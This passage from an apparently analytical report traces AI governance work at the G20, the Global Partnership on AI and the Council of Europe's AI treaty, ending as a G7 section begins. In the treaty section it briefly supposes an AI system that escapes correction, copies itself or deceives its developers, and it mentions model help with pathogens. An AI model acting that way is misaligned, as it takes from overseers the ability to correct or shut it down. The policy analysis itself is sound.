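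G20 leaders focused on other issues at their Riyadh summit in November 2020. Warren (2020), in *The 2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Commitments*, counted 107 commitments in their declaration, including 14 on health and 3 on the digital economy. The G20 Research Group (2020) concluded in its assessment that the summit had done very little on digitalisation.

Italy's presidency in 2021 narrowed the subject to small businesses. The digital ministers met in Trieste on 5 August, and the G20 (2021) published their declaration with an annex of policies to help small firms and start-ups adopt AI. Another annex set out terms of reference for a Digital Economy Working Group, where officials could meet regularly under successive chairs. In Rome in October, the leaders promised to further implement the AI principles while considering the needs of small firms.

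This promise was firmer than the welcome in Osaka, but the leaders set no deadline or measure for it. The G20 Research Group included it among the promises it checked in its *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022). The group rates each member's compliance as full, partial or none. Its reports are the closest thing the G20 has to a review of its work on AI, but the researchers are outsiders with no power to question a government.

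Indonesia chaired the G20 in 2022 and made connectivity, digital skills and cross-border data the main subjects for the group's digital ministers. India chaired it in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. When the leaders met in New Delhi that September, the G7 had been working on advanced AI systems for four months, and the Bletchley Park summit was less than two months away.

The G20 leaders gave AI a section of its own in the New Delhi declaration. They repeated their commitment to the 2019 principles and added several points:

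- a list of matters that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, bias, privacy, safety and appropriate human oversight;
- a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that seeks the greatest benefit and takes the risks into account;
- the use of AI to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- further discussion of how to govern AI internationally.

The leaders did not mention misuse or loss of control in the New Delhi section. The closest topics are safety and human oversight, but the leaders only named them, without explaining what could go wrong or what a developer should do about it. They also did not distinguish the most capable models from other AI, although the G7 and the UK government saw a special danger in those models.

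The leaders did more on crypto-assets in the same declaration. They endorsed recommendations from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to co-ordinate financial regulators, and asked it to promote consistent implementation across countries. They also scheduled a further discussion by finance ministers for the following month. On AI they gave no organisation a task and set no date. This suggests that the lack of a secretariat only partly explains how little they did on AI, since the G20 can hand work to an outside body when its members want results. In 2023 the members had not agreed what they wanted from each other on AI beyond co-operation and more talks. The G20 Research Group selected the promise of more talks for its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), although a government could plausibly have met it by attending a conference.

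### Brazil, South Africa and the United States

The next three chairs approached AI differently. Leaders discussed it again in Rio de Janeiro in 2024, under Brazil's presidency. South Africa formed a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, and in November 2025 the leaders welcomed its work, reaffirmed the 2019 principles and recalled the commitments of New Delhi and Rio, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). The United States favoured growth and lighter regulation. G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026 only acknowledged the AI principles and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They also agreed objectives on AI skills and jobs, and a second set of principles, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*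 (2026). Under these, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider what a society loses when it adopts a technology late.

China and Russia supported the Carolina Principles, as Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that every G20 nation had endorsed them, although his government had said it would not invite South Africa. Eastland also wrote that the principles urge governments to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such clause. The ministers did not mention misuse or loss of control in their statement. At their meeting, however, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission warned of a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international co-ordination,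 according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The principles were to go to the leaders for adoption at their summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026.

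## The Global Partnership on AI: an expert panel that became a project office

By the summer of 2019 the OECD and the G20 had agreed on principles for AI, but neither had a scientific panel to tell governments how the technology was developing. Canada and France had proposed one a year earlier. After two years of negotiation they launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose experts ran practical projects and had no mandate to set standards or make policy.

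### A climate panel for AI

Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron announced the idea in June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, welcomed it as an international study group in *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018). In December 2018, the two governments presented a mandate at a G7 conference for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

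They took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* explained. The IPCC is a UN body whose scientists assess published climate research and whose member governments approve the main summaries line by line, so those governments cannot easily dispute the findings afterwards. A United Nations University article credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the Paris Agreement, and argued that AI was complex and uncertain enough to need a similar "base of facts and benchmarks".

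The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada followed this model only in part. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and become a global point of reference for research on AI. But the mandate included no regular cycle of assessments and no procedure for governments to approve the findings. The panel would also exchange good practice and bring existing initiatives together, which is closer to organising conferences than to the IPCC's work.

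The suggested themes were data access, privacy, trust, adoption, work, law, human rights and the public good. None concerned the dangers of unusually capable systems. However, the mandate covered scientific advances and foresight, so the panel could have taken up misuse or loss of control if its members had asked.

### The American objection

France chaired the G7 in 2019 and kept pushing for the panel. By May, the other G7 members apart from the United States were interested, as were the European Union, India and New Zealand, according to the technology magazine WIRED (2020). When the G7 leaders met in Biarritz that August, they promised only to "continue to explore ways" to share research on AI and bring international initiatives together. The panel was meant to do much of this work, but the leaders did not commit to creating it. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance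 Report* (2020) gave Canada, France and the United Kingdom, among others, full marks for keeping the promise.

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, explained the American position to WIRED. She feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that she considered suitably unrestrictive.

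The fear of heavy-handedness is easier to understand in light of the IPCC. The new body could not bind a government or regulate a company, but the IPCC's reports had no legal force either, and they had prepared the ground for international agreements. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that democracies needed common rules if they did not want governments to use AI to control their populations, as he said China did. France and Canada responded to the concern about duplication by saying that the OECD would partly support the new body, whose work would complement the OECD's own.

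The United States joined in May 2020. *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, a story based on an interview with the Associated Press, gives two reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, wanted democracies to counter Chinese influence on international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. He said American negotiators had also secured changes to the group's scope, so that it would neither set standards nor make policy. Kay Mathiesen, a scholar of computer ethics, pointed out in the same story that even if the United States had stayed out, American companies might have had to follow rules made by the rest of the G7. The timing also suited the United States, which chaired the G7 that year and could launch the partnership at a meeting it led.

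Macron had used the new name before this agreement, announcing a "Global Partnership" at a Paris forum in October 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore. The change in purpose mattered more than the new name. In 2018 Canada and France wanted analysis "to guide AI policy development", but in June 2020 the UK government and the other founders instead promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities.

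GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) had the partnership apply existing principles "rather than developing high-level AI norms or policy" and barred it from working on national defence. The document retained a trace of the original plan in giving GPAI the task of assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase that closely follows the IPCC's statement of its role. But GPAI's closest equivalent to a global assessment was an annual report that summarised its own projects and described trends in AI.

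### How the partnership worked

GPAI had separate bodies for governments and experts, each with its own support staff. The members revised the rules in November 2022, and the arrangements below were in force when the UK was preparing its summit.

| Body | Who took part | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or their deputies from every member | Met once a year, admitted members and approved themes |
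| Executive Council | Officials from every member | Met three times a year, approved projects and appointed experts |
| Steering Committee | Six government and six expert representatives | Combined project proposals into a yearly work plan |
| Multistakeholder Expert Group | All GPAI experts | Proposed themes and wrote the annual report |
| Four working groups | Experts in each field | Proposed and carried out projects |
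| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD | Served the Council and the Steering Committee |
| Centres in Montréal and Paris | Staff of national AI organisations | Served the experts and supported their projects |

According to GPAI's website, the Montréal centre supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, ran the Paris centre. Bengio, who later led the scientific report on advanced AI, was one of the first co-chairs of the responsible AI group.

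The experts served for three years without pay and represented only themselves. Each member could nominate three, and other people could nominate themselves, even if they came from countries outside GPAI. With 29 members, the rules allowed at most 174 experts.

Each year, the experts and the incoming chair suggested themes, which the ministers approved. A working group then proposed projects on those themes, and the Steering Committee assembled them into a work plan for the Executive Council's approval. The working group chose at least three of its experts to lead each project, and the centre in Montréal or Paris organised meetings and could hire outside researchers. Governments could comment on a draft, but only the project's leaders had to approve the final text. The ministers then welcomed and discussed the results.

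Under this procedure, governments chose the subjects and experts wrote the conclusions. The experts could therefore publish an awkward finding without every member's consent. But the findings committed nobody, and each report carried a disclaimer to that effect. An IPCC summary has more political weight because governments negotiate it.

### A detector for every new model

In July 2023, for example, a group from GPAI's project on the governance of social media proposed a law on foundation models in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). Any organisation that developed a new state-of-the-art model would have to show, before release, that it could reliably detect the model's output. It would also have to offer the public a free tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given text,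 image or other item.

The 16 authors did not prescribe a method, but they described several for text:

- a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's choice of words;
- a classifier, a program that looks for the statistical features of machine-written text;
- a log of everything the model has produced, which the developer can search as a plagiarism checker searches published essays.

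They thought the log best withstood attempts to hide a text's origin by paraphrasing it. The developer would have to show that the chosen method worked against people trying to defeat it.

Detectors would mainly help teachers marking essays, social media companies looking for disinformation campaigns, and police dealing with fraudulent messages. Knott and colleagues also argued more generally that people who mistake a machine's text for a person's are misled about a basic fact of communication, and that a right to know the difference is hard to enforce without a detector.

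Their precedent was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, in stages between February and November 2019. During that period, the company and its partners tested ways to detect the model's text. People did badly. Classifiers were about 95 per cent accurate on texts of around 200 words, but only 74 per cent accurate in the worst case, when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. Knott and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not documented the release of its later models as systematically, and they wanted the law to restore the practice.

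Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low for some of these uses. If the errors fell evenly on human and machine texts, a teacher who checked 100 honest essays would wrongly suspect about five students. A log works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can record what a downloaded copy produces elsewhere. The paper acknowledged that small open-source developers would make enforcement harder, and it left open how accurate a detector should be, what counted as a state-of-the-art model, and how to treat text that a person had edited.

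The proposal for legislation was surprising because GPAI was supposed to leave policy alone. The report also discussed an international agreement and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for oversight. The experts could do this because the report expressed their personal opinions and the working group could release it without a vote by the governments. Their independence thus partly offset the limits that the United States had negotiated.

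Knott and colleagues revised the argument in a journal article published on 28 October 2023, four days before the Bletchley summit. They extended the proposed rule from state-of-the-art models to any foundation model intended for public use. The wider scope suited the rule's purpose, because models slightly behind the frontier can also produce convincing disinformation. But it moved the proposal away from the UK government's concern with the most capable models.

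### Whether GPAI studied frontier risks

The detection project addressed misuse in the form of large-scale deception, and its only references to criminals concerned impersonation and fraud. It did not address biological weapons or systems that resist correction. When comparing AI with arms control, Knott and colleagues wrote that foundation models "don't pose direct risks to life and limb". Three months later, the UK government's discussion paper described how AI might assist work with dangerous pathogens.

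A lack of suitable experts cannot explain this. Bengio and Russell, who had both warned publicly about losing control of advanced AI, were among the authors. But they were working on a social media project, within a programme whose themes the member governments had approved. One report cannot establish what all four working groups studied before November 2023. GPAI's rules excluded a project on dangerous capabilities only where it touched on national defence.

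The governments set different priorities. In 2020 the founders asked the experts to begin with the use of AI against COVID-19, and the responsible AI group had a subgroup on the pandemic. In December 2023 ministers chose sustainable agriculture as a new priority, including AI that could help farmers raise production and cope with drought.

That ministerial meeting took place in New Delhi on 13 December, six weeks after Bletchley. It lasted four and a half hours, and all 29 members adopted the declaration, India's minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar told reporters (Outlook Business, *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration*, 2023). In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers recognised that advanced AI systems were improving rapidly and listed concerns about misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, intellectual property,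 personal data, human rights and democratic values. They did not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, although many of the same governments had discussed these dangers at Bletchley. They also noted GPAI's contribution to the G7 leaders' statement on advanced AI. The G7 had asked GPAI to run projects on the subject.

### Money, duplication and missing members

GPAI's central budget was small. Each member was expected to pay an equal share of the secretariat's costs, and by 2024 that share had reached €54,000 a year, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 members paid in full. This money funded the office that served the governments. The partnership as a whole cost more, because Canada and France also funded their own centres. The working groups relied on voluntary contributions from members and outsiders for individual projects. Any member could block a significant outside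 contribution, which protected the experts from unwelcome sponsors but made their funding less certain.

The connection between experts and governments was also weak. The secretariat, which dealt with the governments, had no role in the technical content of the experts' work. Experts met officials in the Steering Committee and at workshops, but there was no set process for bringing a finished report into any country's policy. At the end of 2023 the ministers wanted closer collaboration between members and experts and more public attention for the results. However, the distance allowed experts to publish proposals that some governments might have blocked.

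Parker's complaint about duplication was partly right. The OECD had launched its own expert network four months before GPAI. By 2024 GPAI had a group on data governance and the OECD had one on data and privacy. GPAI's group on responsible AI similarly overlapped with the OECD's work on risk and accountability, and the OECD's programme on AI, work, innovation and skills, which had run since 2020, covered much the same ground as GPAI's other two groups. The founders had foreseen the problem and invited the OECD to take part in every working group. That may have prevented identical projects, but governments still had to follow two sets of meetings. In its defence, GPAI could say that its groups were able to build tools and datasets as well as analyse policy.

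In its introductory slides, GPAI (2020) promised to take "particular account" of emerging and developing countries, and its rules later reserved a Steering Committee seat for one of them. But of the 28 countries that belonged at the end of 2023, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were outside the OECD. Senegal was the only African member, and neither China nor Russia belonged.

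The equal fee was a heavier burden for Senegal than for the United States, although members could grant exceptions. An applicant also had to endorse the OECD's principles and satisfy existing members about its record on responsible AI and its region's expertise. These conditions kept the group like-minded but excluded countries that most needed help with AI policy.

### The merger with the OECD

When the ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023, they promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". But the OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to expire that month, and talks on a new one had failed. The members obtained an extension until 30 June 2024 and formed a working group on GPAI's future.

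The Executive Council could either find a new home for the secretariat or form a joint partnership with the OECD. On 7 March it chose the partnership, as GPAI (2024) recorded in its concept note for the merger. It approved the details on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, counting silence as consent. India, which held the chair, announced the result at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

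All members of the OECD and GPAI now take part as equals. The OECD's core budget covers most of the costs, and members that do not contribute to it pay €20,000 a year. The two expert networks have merged. Canada, France and Japan still fund centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo.

The merger also changed who controls the reports. The secretariat now drafts them with the experts, and a plenary of all the member governments must approve them by consensus before they can carry the GPAI name. A single member could therefore block a proposal like the one on detectors. Experts may still publish such a proposal under a separate, affiliated brand, but without money from the partnership's budget. Approved reports now have the governments' agreement, which GPAI's earlier reports lacked. The plenary also discusses AI governance and policy, which the United States had tried to keep GPAI out of in 2020.

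The list of risks also changed. In their July 2024 declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) listed safety, security and "potential malicious uses" of advanced AI first, but they still did not mention loss of control.

In 2026 the partnership has 46 member countries and the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The number of countries has risen by two since the merger, with Malta and Saudi Arabia joining in February, when ministers met in New Delhi alongside India's AI summit. The share of member countries from outside the OECD has still fallen, from 6 of 28 before the merger to 8 of 46, because the merger brought in every remaining OECD country.

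GPAI (2026) listed its current projects after that meeting. They include data on national policies, computing capacity and investment, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership, and further work on agriculture. Two other projects are closer to frontier risk, an analysis of AI agents and improvements to the system companies use to report on the G7's code of conduct. The ministers called the merger a success, but they were judging their own decision, and most of the projects they cited continue the OECD's earlier work.

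The two organisations overlapped, and the members' decision to merge them suggests that practical projects did not need a separate secretariat and council. But the merger does not by itself show that a separate body was unnecessary. The members chose the OECD under a deadline, after talks about the existing arrangement had failed. All 28 countries stayed, and they kept the experts, the national centres and the name.

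With a larger budget, GPAI could have hired more researchers and run more projects, perhaps including one on dangerous models, but it would still have been constrained by the limits on policy work and the themes that governments preferred. Canada and France had most wanted an authoritative assessment of the science in 2018, though that function had already faded by the launch. Governments later sought independent assessment again through the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel.

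## The Council of Europe: a treaty built on human rights

The Council of Europe was the only one of the five forums to write a treaty on AI. Its members began preparing it in 2019 and were still negotiating when the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023. They loosened several obligations to win the signatures of the United States and its allies. As of December 2026, the treaty is still not in force.

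### Why a human rights organisation took up AI

The Council of Europe is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. All 27 European Union countries belong to it, along with 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that apply directly to companies.

The two organisations also approached AI differently. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the treaty with the EU's AI Act, which took product safety rules as its model. If a welfare office wanted software to flag suspected fraud, a product regulator would check whether the software met the required standards before the office bought it. A human rights lawyer would care more about whether a family that lost its benefits could find out why and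 challenge the decision.

In 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, which countries outside Europe have also joined. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) later argued that only legal regulation could avoid or reduce the risks AI poses to democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and proposed a binding instrument that non-members could join.

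### From a feasibility study to negotiations

The Committee of Ministers, which takes decisions for the member governments, met in Helsinki on 16 and 17 May 2019, a few days before the OECD adopted its principles, and agreed to examine a legal framework for AI. In September it set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) and asked it to consult widely and study whether such a framework was feasible.

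One of the options in CAHAI's December 2020 study was a framework convention, which the Council of Europe rarely uses. An ordinary convention contains concrete obligations and can give rights to people and companies, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in carrying them out. CAHAI thought that detailed obligations might be premature for AI and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. It also expected more states to accept a looser text, and it recommended wording the treaty so that countries outside Europe could easily join. The wish to include those countries later gave them a strong bargaining position.

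The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and had held ten plenary sessions by March 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the negotiators came from its 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The organisation says 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also contributed. China did not take part, nor did Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

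The EU slowed the start of negotiations because it wanted to settle its AI Act first. In August 2022 the European Commission told EU governments to stay out of the talks for the time being, according to *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by Statewatch, a civil liberties group that also released the treaty's first draft. The Commission was given a mandate to negotiate for the EU that November. At that point the treaty was due by 15 November 2023, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. In May 2023 the leaders of the member states met in Reykjavík and made completing the treaty a priority. CAI finished its first reading of the text on 2 June, according to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

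| Date | Text | Status and main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Zero draft | The chair's proposal; covered public and private actors and gave specific rights to people affected by AI |
| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft | Largely the same content; CAI published it in February |
| 7 July 2023 | Consolidated working draft | No explicit reference to private actors in the scope; fewer specific rights |
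| 18 December 2023 | Draft after the second reading | Every provision still open to further scrutiny by governments |
| March 2024 | Final draft | CAI adopted it and sent it to the Committee of Ministers |

### The text on 1 November 2023

When the Bletchley summit opened, the latest public text of the treaty was the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 7 July. CAI had held another plenary in late October, but it published no new draft until December.

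Much of the July draft had not yet been agreed. An asterisk marked each provision that the chair and secretariat had proposed but CAI had not yet discussed. Asterisks appeared on 21 of the 34 articles, including every article on scope, principles, remedies and risk management. Square brackets marked wording still in dispute, such as the whole article on settling disagreements between states. The last digit of the year of signature was also in brackets.

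The draft required each state that joined to ensure that AI was compatible with its human rights obligations, to protect democratic institutions from manipulation, and to adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and safety. People affected by an AI system's decision would be able to contest it, which would require records of how an authority or company had used the system. The draft defined an AI system broadly, and the negotiators later replaced its definition with the OECD's.

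A few days before the July draft appeared, civil society groups warned against turning established rights into "mere principles", in a statement published by the Swiss digital rights organisation Digitale Gesellschaft (2023). The draft moved in the direction they feared. The zero drafts had contained a right to see the relevant records and a right to have a person review a decision. The July draft instead obliged states to provide effective remedies and procedures. It kept a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, but the final treaty reduced this to a duty on states to provide for notice.

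The draft provided for a Conference of the Parties to oversee the treaty, where government representatives would discuss problems, exchange information and consider amendments. The conference could not fine a government or inspect a company. Each state would also need an independent domestic body with enough power and money to supervise compliance. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the human rights convention, and Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to influence human rights standards in this way. However, the court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

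### Whether the treaty should cover companies

The most serious dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. In the zero drafts, it applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". This scope article, which Stoyanova quotes, was broader than Statewatch's description of the zero draft as covering only the public sector. The July draft applied to AI systems that might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without specifying who operated them.

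The United States wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) described an American-led push to leave companies out, in which the US delegation proposed an opt-in that would let each state extend the treaty to the private sector. The negotiating positions remain confidential, so the American reasons must partly be inferred. The United States had no general federal law on AI, and a treaty that covered companies would have committed it to regulating them.

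The British position was similar. In September 2022, British officials sent initial comments that, unlike those of several other delegations, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector. The officials were more concerned that the treaty might hold back innovation or burden companies unnecessarily. Statewatch noted that they wrote the comments between two British governments, so the comments are weak evidence of what ministers wanted at the time. The United Kingdom later took the American side anyway.

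The EU opposed the opt-in. It hoped the treaty would become an international benchmark for its own rules, which apply to companies. Many organisations and experts also called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors in an open letter published by ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group. A job applicant suffers the same discrimination whether a ministry or a supermarket runs the faulty hiring software. The case for equal coverage is even stronger for frontier AI, because private companies develop most of the leading models. A treaty limited to public authorities would have no effect on such a company until a government bought or used its product.

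The talks reached deadlock at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to the American law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only the United Kingdom was a member of the Council of Europe. The other four had no vote, as the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* pointed out. They still had leverage because the members wanted a treaty with global reach and several of the leading AI developers were American.

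The negotiators reached a compromise in March. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare its choice. Companies that act for a public authority, such as a contractor running a benefits system, fall under the same rules as the authority.

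Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles and obligations to companies, which the EU will do through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart in practice. According to the official explanatory report, a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concluded that exemptions for most private sector activities would probably limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemptions" is too strong a word, since the treaty does not allow any party to ignore companies. But the practical objection is sound, because a government could claim to meet its obligation by supporting a voluntary code such as the G7's, even if the developers of the most dangerous models did little to follow it.

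### National security and defence

Civil society groups also opposed exemptions for national security and defence. *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), presented their call to reject blanket exemptions. Security agencies can use AI to follow journalists or identify protesters, so a treaty that exempts these agencies may leave out some of the worst abuses. The drafters of July 2023 knew of this problem, and one of their bracketed proposals for the preamble condemned states that used AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship.

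Governments were cautious because they did not want to disclose the methods of their intelligence services, and because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes national defence from its work. The European Commission wanted to keep the treaty in line with the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, this effort produced exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement much broader than those in the Act. The United States was therefore not responsible for every concession.

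The July text let a state depart from the principles for reasons such as national security, defence and public safety, but only where its own law and international obligations already allowed this. The final treaty gives governments more room. It excludes national defence entirely, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. For example, an intelligence agency could develop a model for breaking into foreign computer networks without following the treaty's rules on risk assessment.

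### The closed drafting group

The dispute over civil society arose because non-governmental organisations could attend CAI's plenaries as observers, but the detailed bargaining moved to a drafting group of states. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, traced the proposal for this group to the United States, which wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

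The way CAI made the change was also disputed. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the committee never formally decided to close the group, and that the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision. They attributed this to American pressure and to the Council of Europe's wish for the United States to sign the treaty. Their account is hard to check without the records.

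CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality in February 2023, after leaks about particular delegations' positions. He said delegates needed to be able to speak without being quoted in public, and promised other ways to keep the process open. Secrecy was also normal for the Council of Europe, which had refused in 1965 to publish the preparatory work on its treaties. The organisations could still comment on every substantive chapter during the first reading.

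Comments are less useful when the commenters cannot see which governments object and why. In a statement about the final draft, CAIDP, an American AI policy research group that took part as an observer, recognised the treaty's importance but complained of a "secretive procedure". In 2025, after the negotiations had ended, Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents, and the secretariat replied that the positions of individual states were not publicly accessible. This makes it difficult to establish how much each delegation contributed to weakening the text.

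### A dangerous model under the treaty

None of these disputes was specifically about frontier AI, and the July draft does not distinguish the most capable models from other systems. Several of its articles could still apply to them. The model in the earlier example, for instance, could guide an untrained person through producing a pathogen. An attack with that pathogen would kill people, and states must protect the right to life against private attackers as well as their own officials. A government could therefore treat the model as a threat to human rights and bring it under the treaty.

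Article 15, on risk management, would then be the most useful provision. The state would require the developer to identify and reduce risks, taking account of how severe, lasting and reversible the harm might be. The developer would have to repeat this throughout the model's life and keep records. "If appropriate", the state would also require tests before the model's first use. This requirement is closer to the testing discussed at the Bletchley summit than anything in the OECD and G20 principles.

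Article 12, on safe innovation, covered the earlier stage of research, when states would provide a controlled environment for tests, supervised by their authorities. Article 11 included security and cybersecurity, which could support measures against model theft. Under Article 24, governments would share information about significant risks, including those found in research. Britain might, for instance, warn other parties that a new model had shown an unexpected ability in biology. But governments had to share this information only "as appropriate", and the draft set no threshold at which a warning became compulsory.

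The draft fitted misuse risk less well in other respects. Article 15 tied risk assessment to the "context and intended use" of a system, and no developer intends its general-purpose model for biological attacks. Research and development were outside the treaty unless tests or other uses might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could argue that this exempted a model still in training, even though someone could steal the model during training. The power to impose a moratorium or ban covered only "certain uses" of AI. A ban on using a model to make pathogens would not deter a terrorist. The state would need to stop the developer from releasing the model, or perhaps from training it, and the draft did not clearly provide for either.

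The UK government's discussion paper describes two routes to loss of control. The treaty is relatively well suited to the gradual route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. It protects democratic institutions and provides for human oversight, and the July draft included the option of dealing with a human where appropriate. If a ministry let software decide most of its cases, the treaty's safeguards would give citizens some means of resisting.

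The treaty is much weaker against a system that tries to escape correction. The draft covered oversight and decommissioning and considered irreversible harm, but it contained no test for whether an agent could copy itself or deceive its developers, and no requirement to show that a shutdown would work. Its remedies also depend on a person being able to identify the system that harmed them, obtain its records and challenge a decision, so they would be of little help after a permanent and catastrophic loss of control.

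The later negotiations did not close these gaps. The final treaty replaced the article on safety, security and robustness with a principle of reliability. The July draft required states to create mechanisms for moratoria, bans or similar measures, whereas the Council of Europe now describes bans and moratoria as an option for the authorities. The final preamble, reproduced by PACE, encourages governments to consider wider risks to health, the environment and employment, but a preamble imposes no separate duty.

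The treaty allows stronger protection than it requires, so countries can still adopt firm rules for frontier models. The EU has done so in the AI Act, which sets separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, but these would apply even without the treaty.

### Adoption, signatures and ratification

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius on 5 September, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day.

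Canada had negotiated the text and consulted its public, but it did not sign at first (Meyer, 2024, *The first international treaty on AI governance*). It signed with Japan on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris AI summit. All four governments that had threatened to stay out alongside the United States have therefore signed the compromise.

Of the 57 states that negotiated the treaty, 20 have signed it, along with the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry dated 23 October 2026 in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Some accounts confuse the negotiating states with the signatories. Fifteen of the signatory states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country is listed separately.

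Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if four governments had ratified it the day after the date of the Dutch entry, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. On 2 December 2026, the latest notices on the front page of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office showed no new signature or ratification of the treaty.

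*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new domestic rules, all of which take time. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop common expectations about how to apply the treaty's broad wording. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules when they sign, before the institutions that would examine their conduct have begun work.

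## The G7: from a leaders' request to a code of conduct in five months

The G7 leaders asked for talks on generative AI in May 2023 and had a code of conduct by the end of October, while the Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty. Only seven governments and the European Union had to agree, and the code bound none of them. But it was the first text in which any of the five forums asked developers to test whether their models could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, or could copy themselves.

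### Statements before 2023

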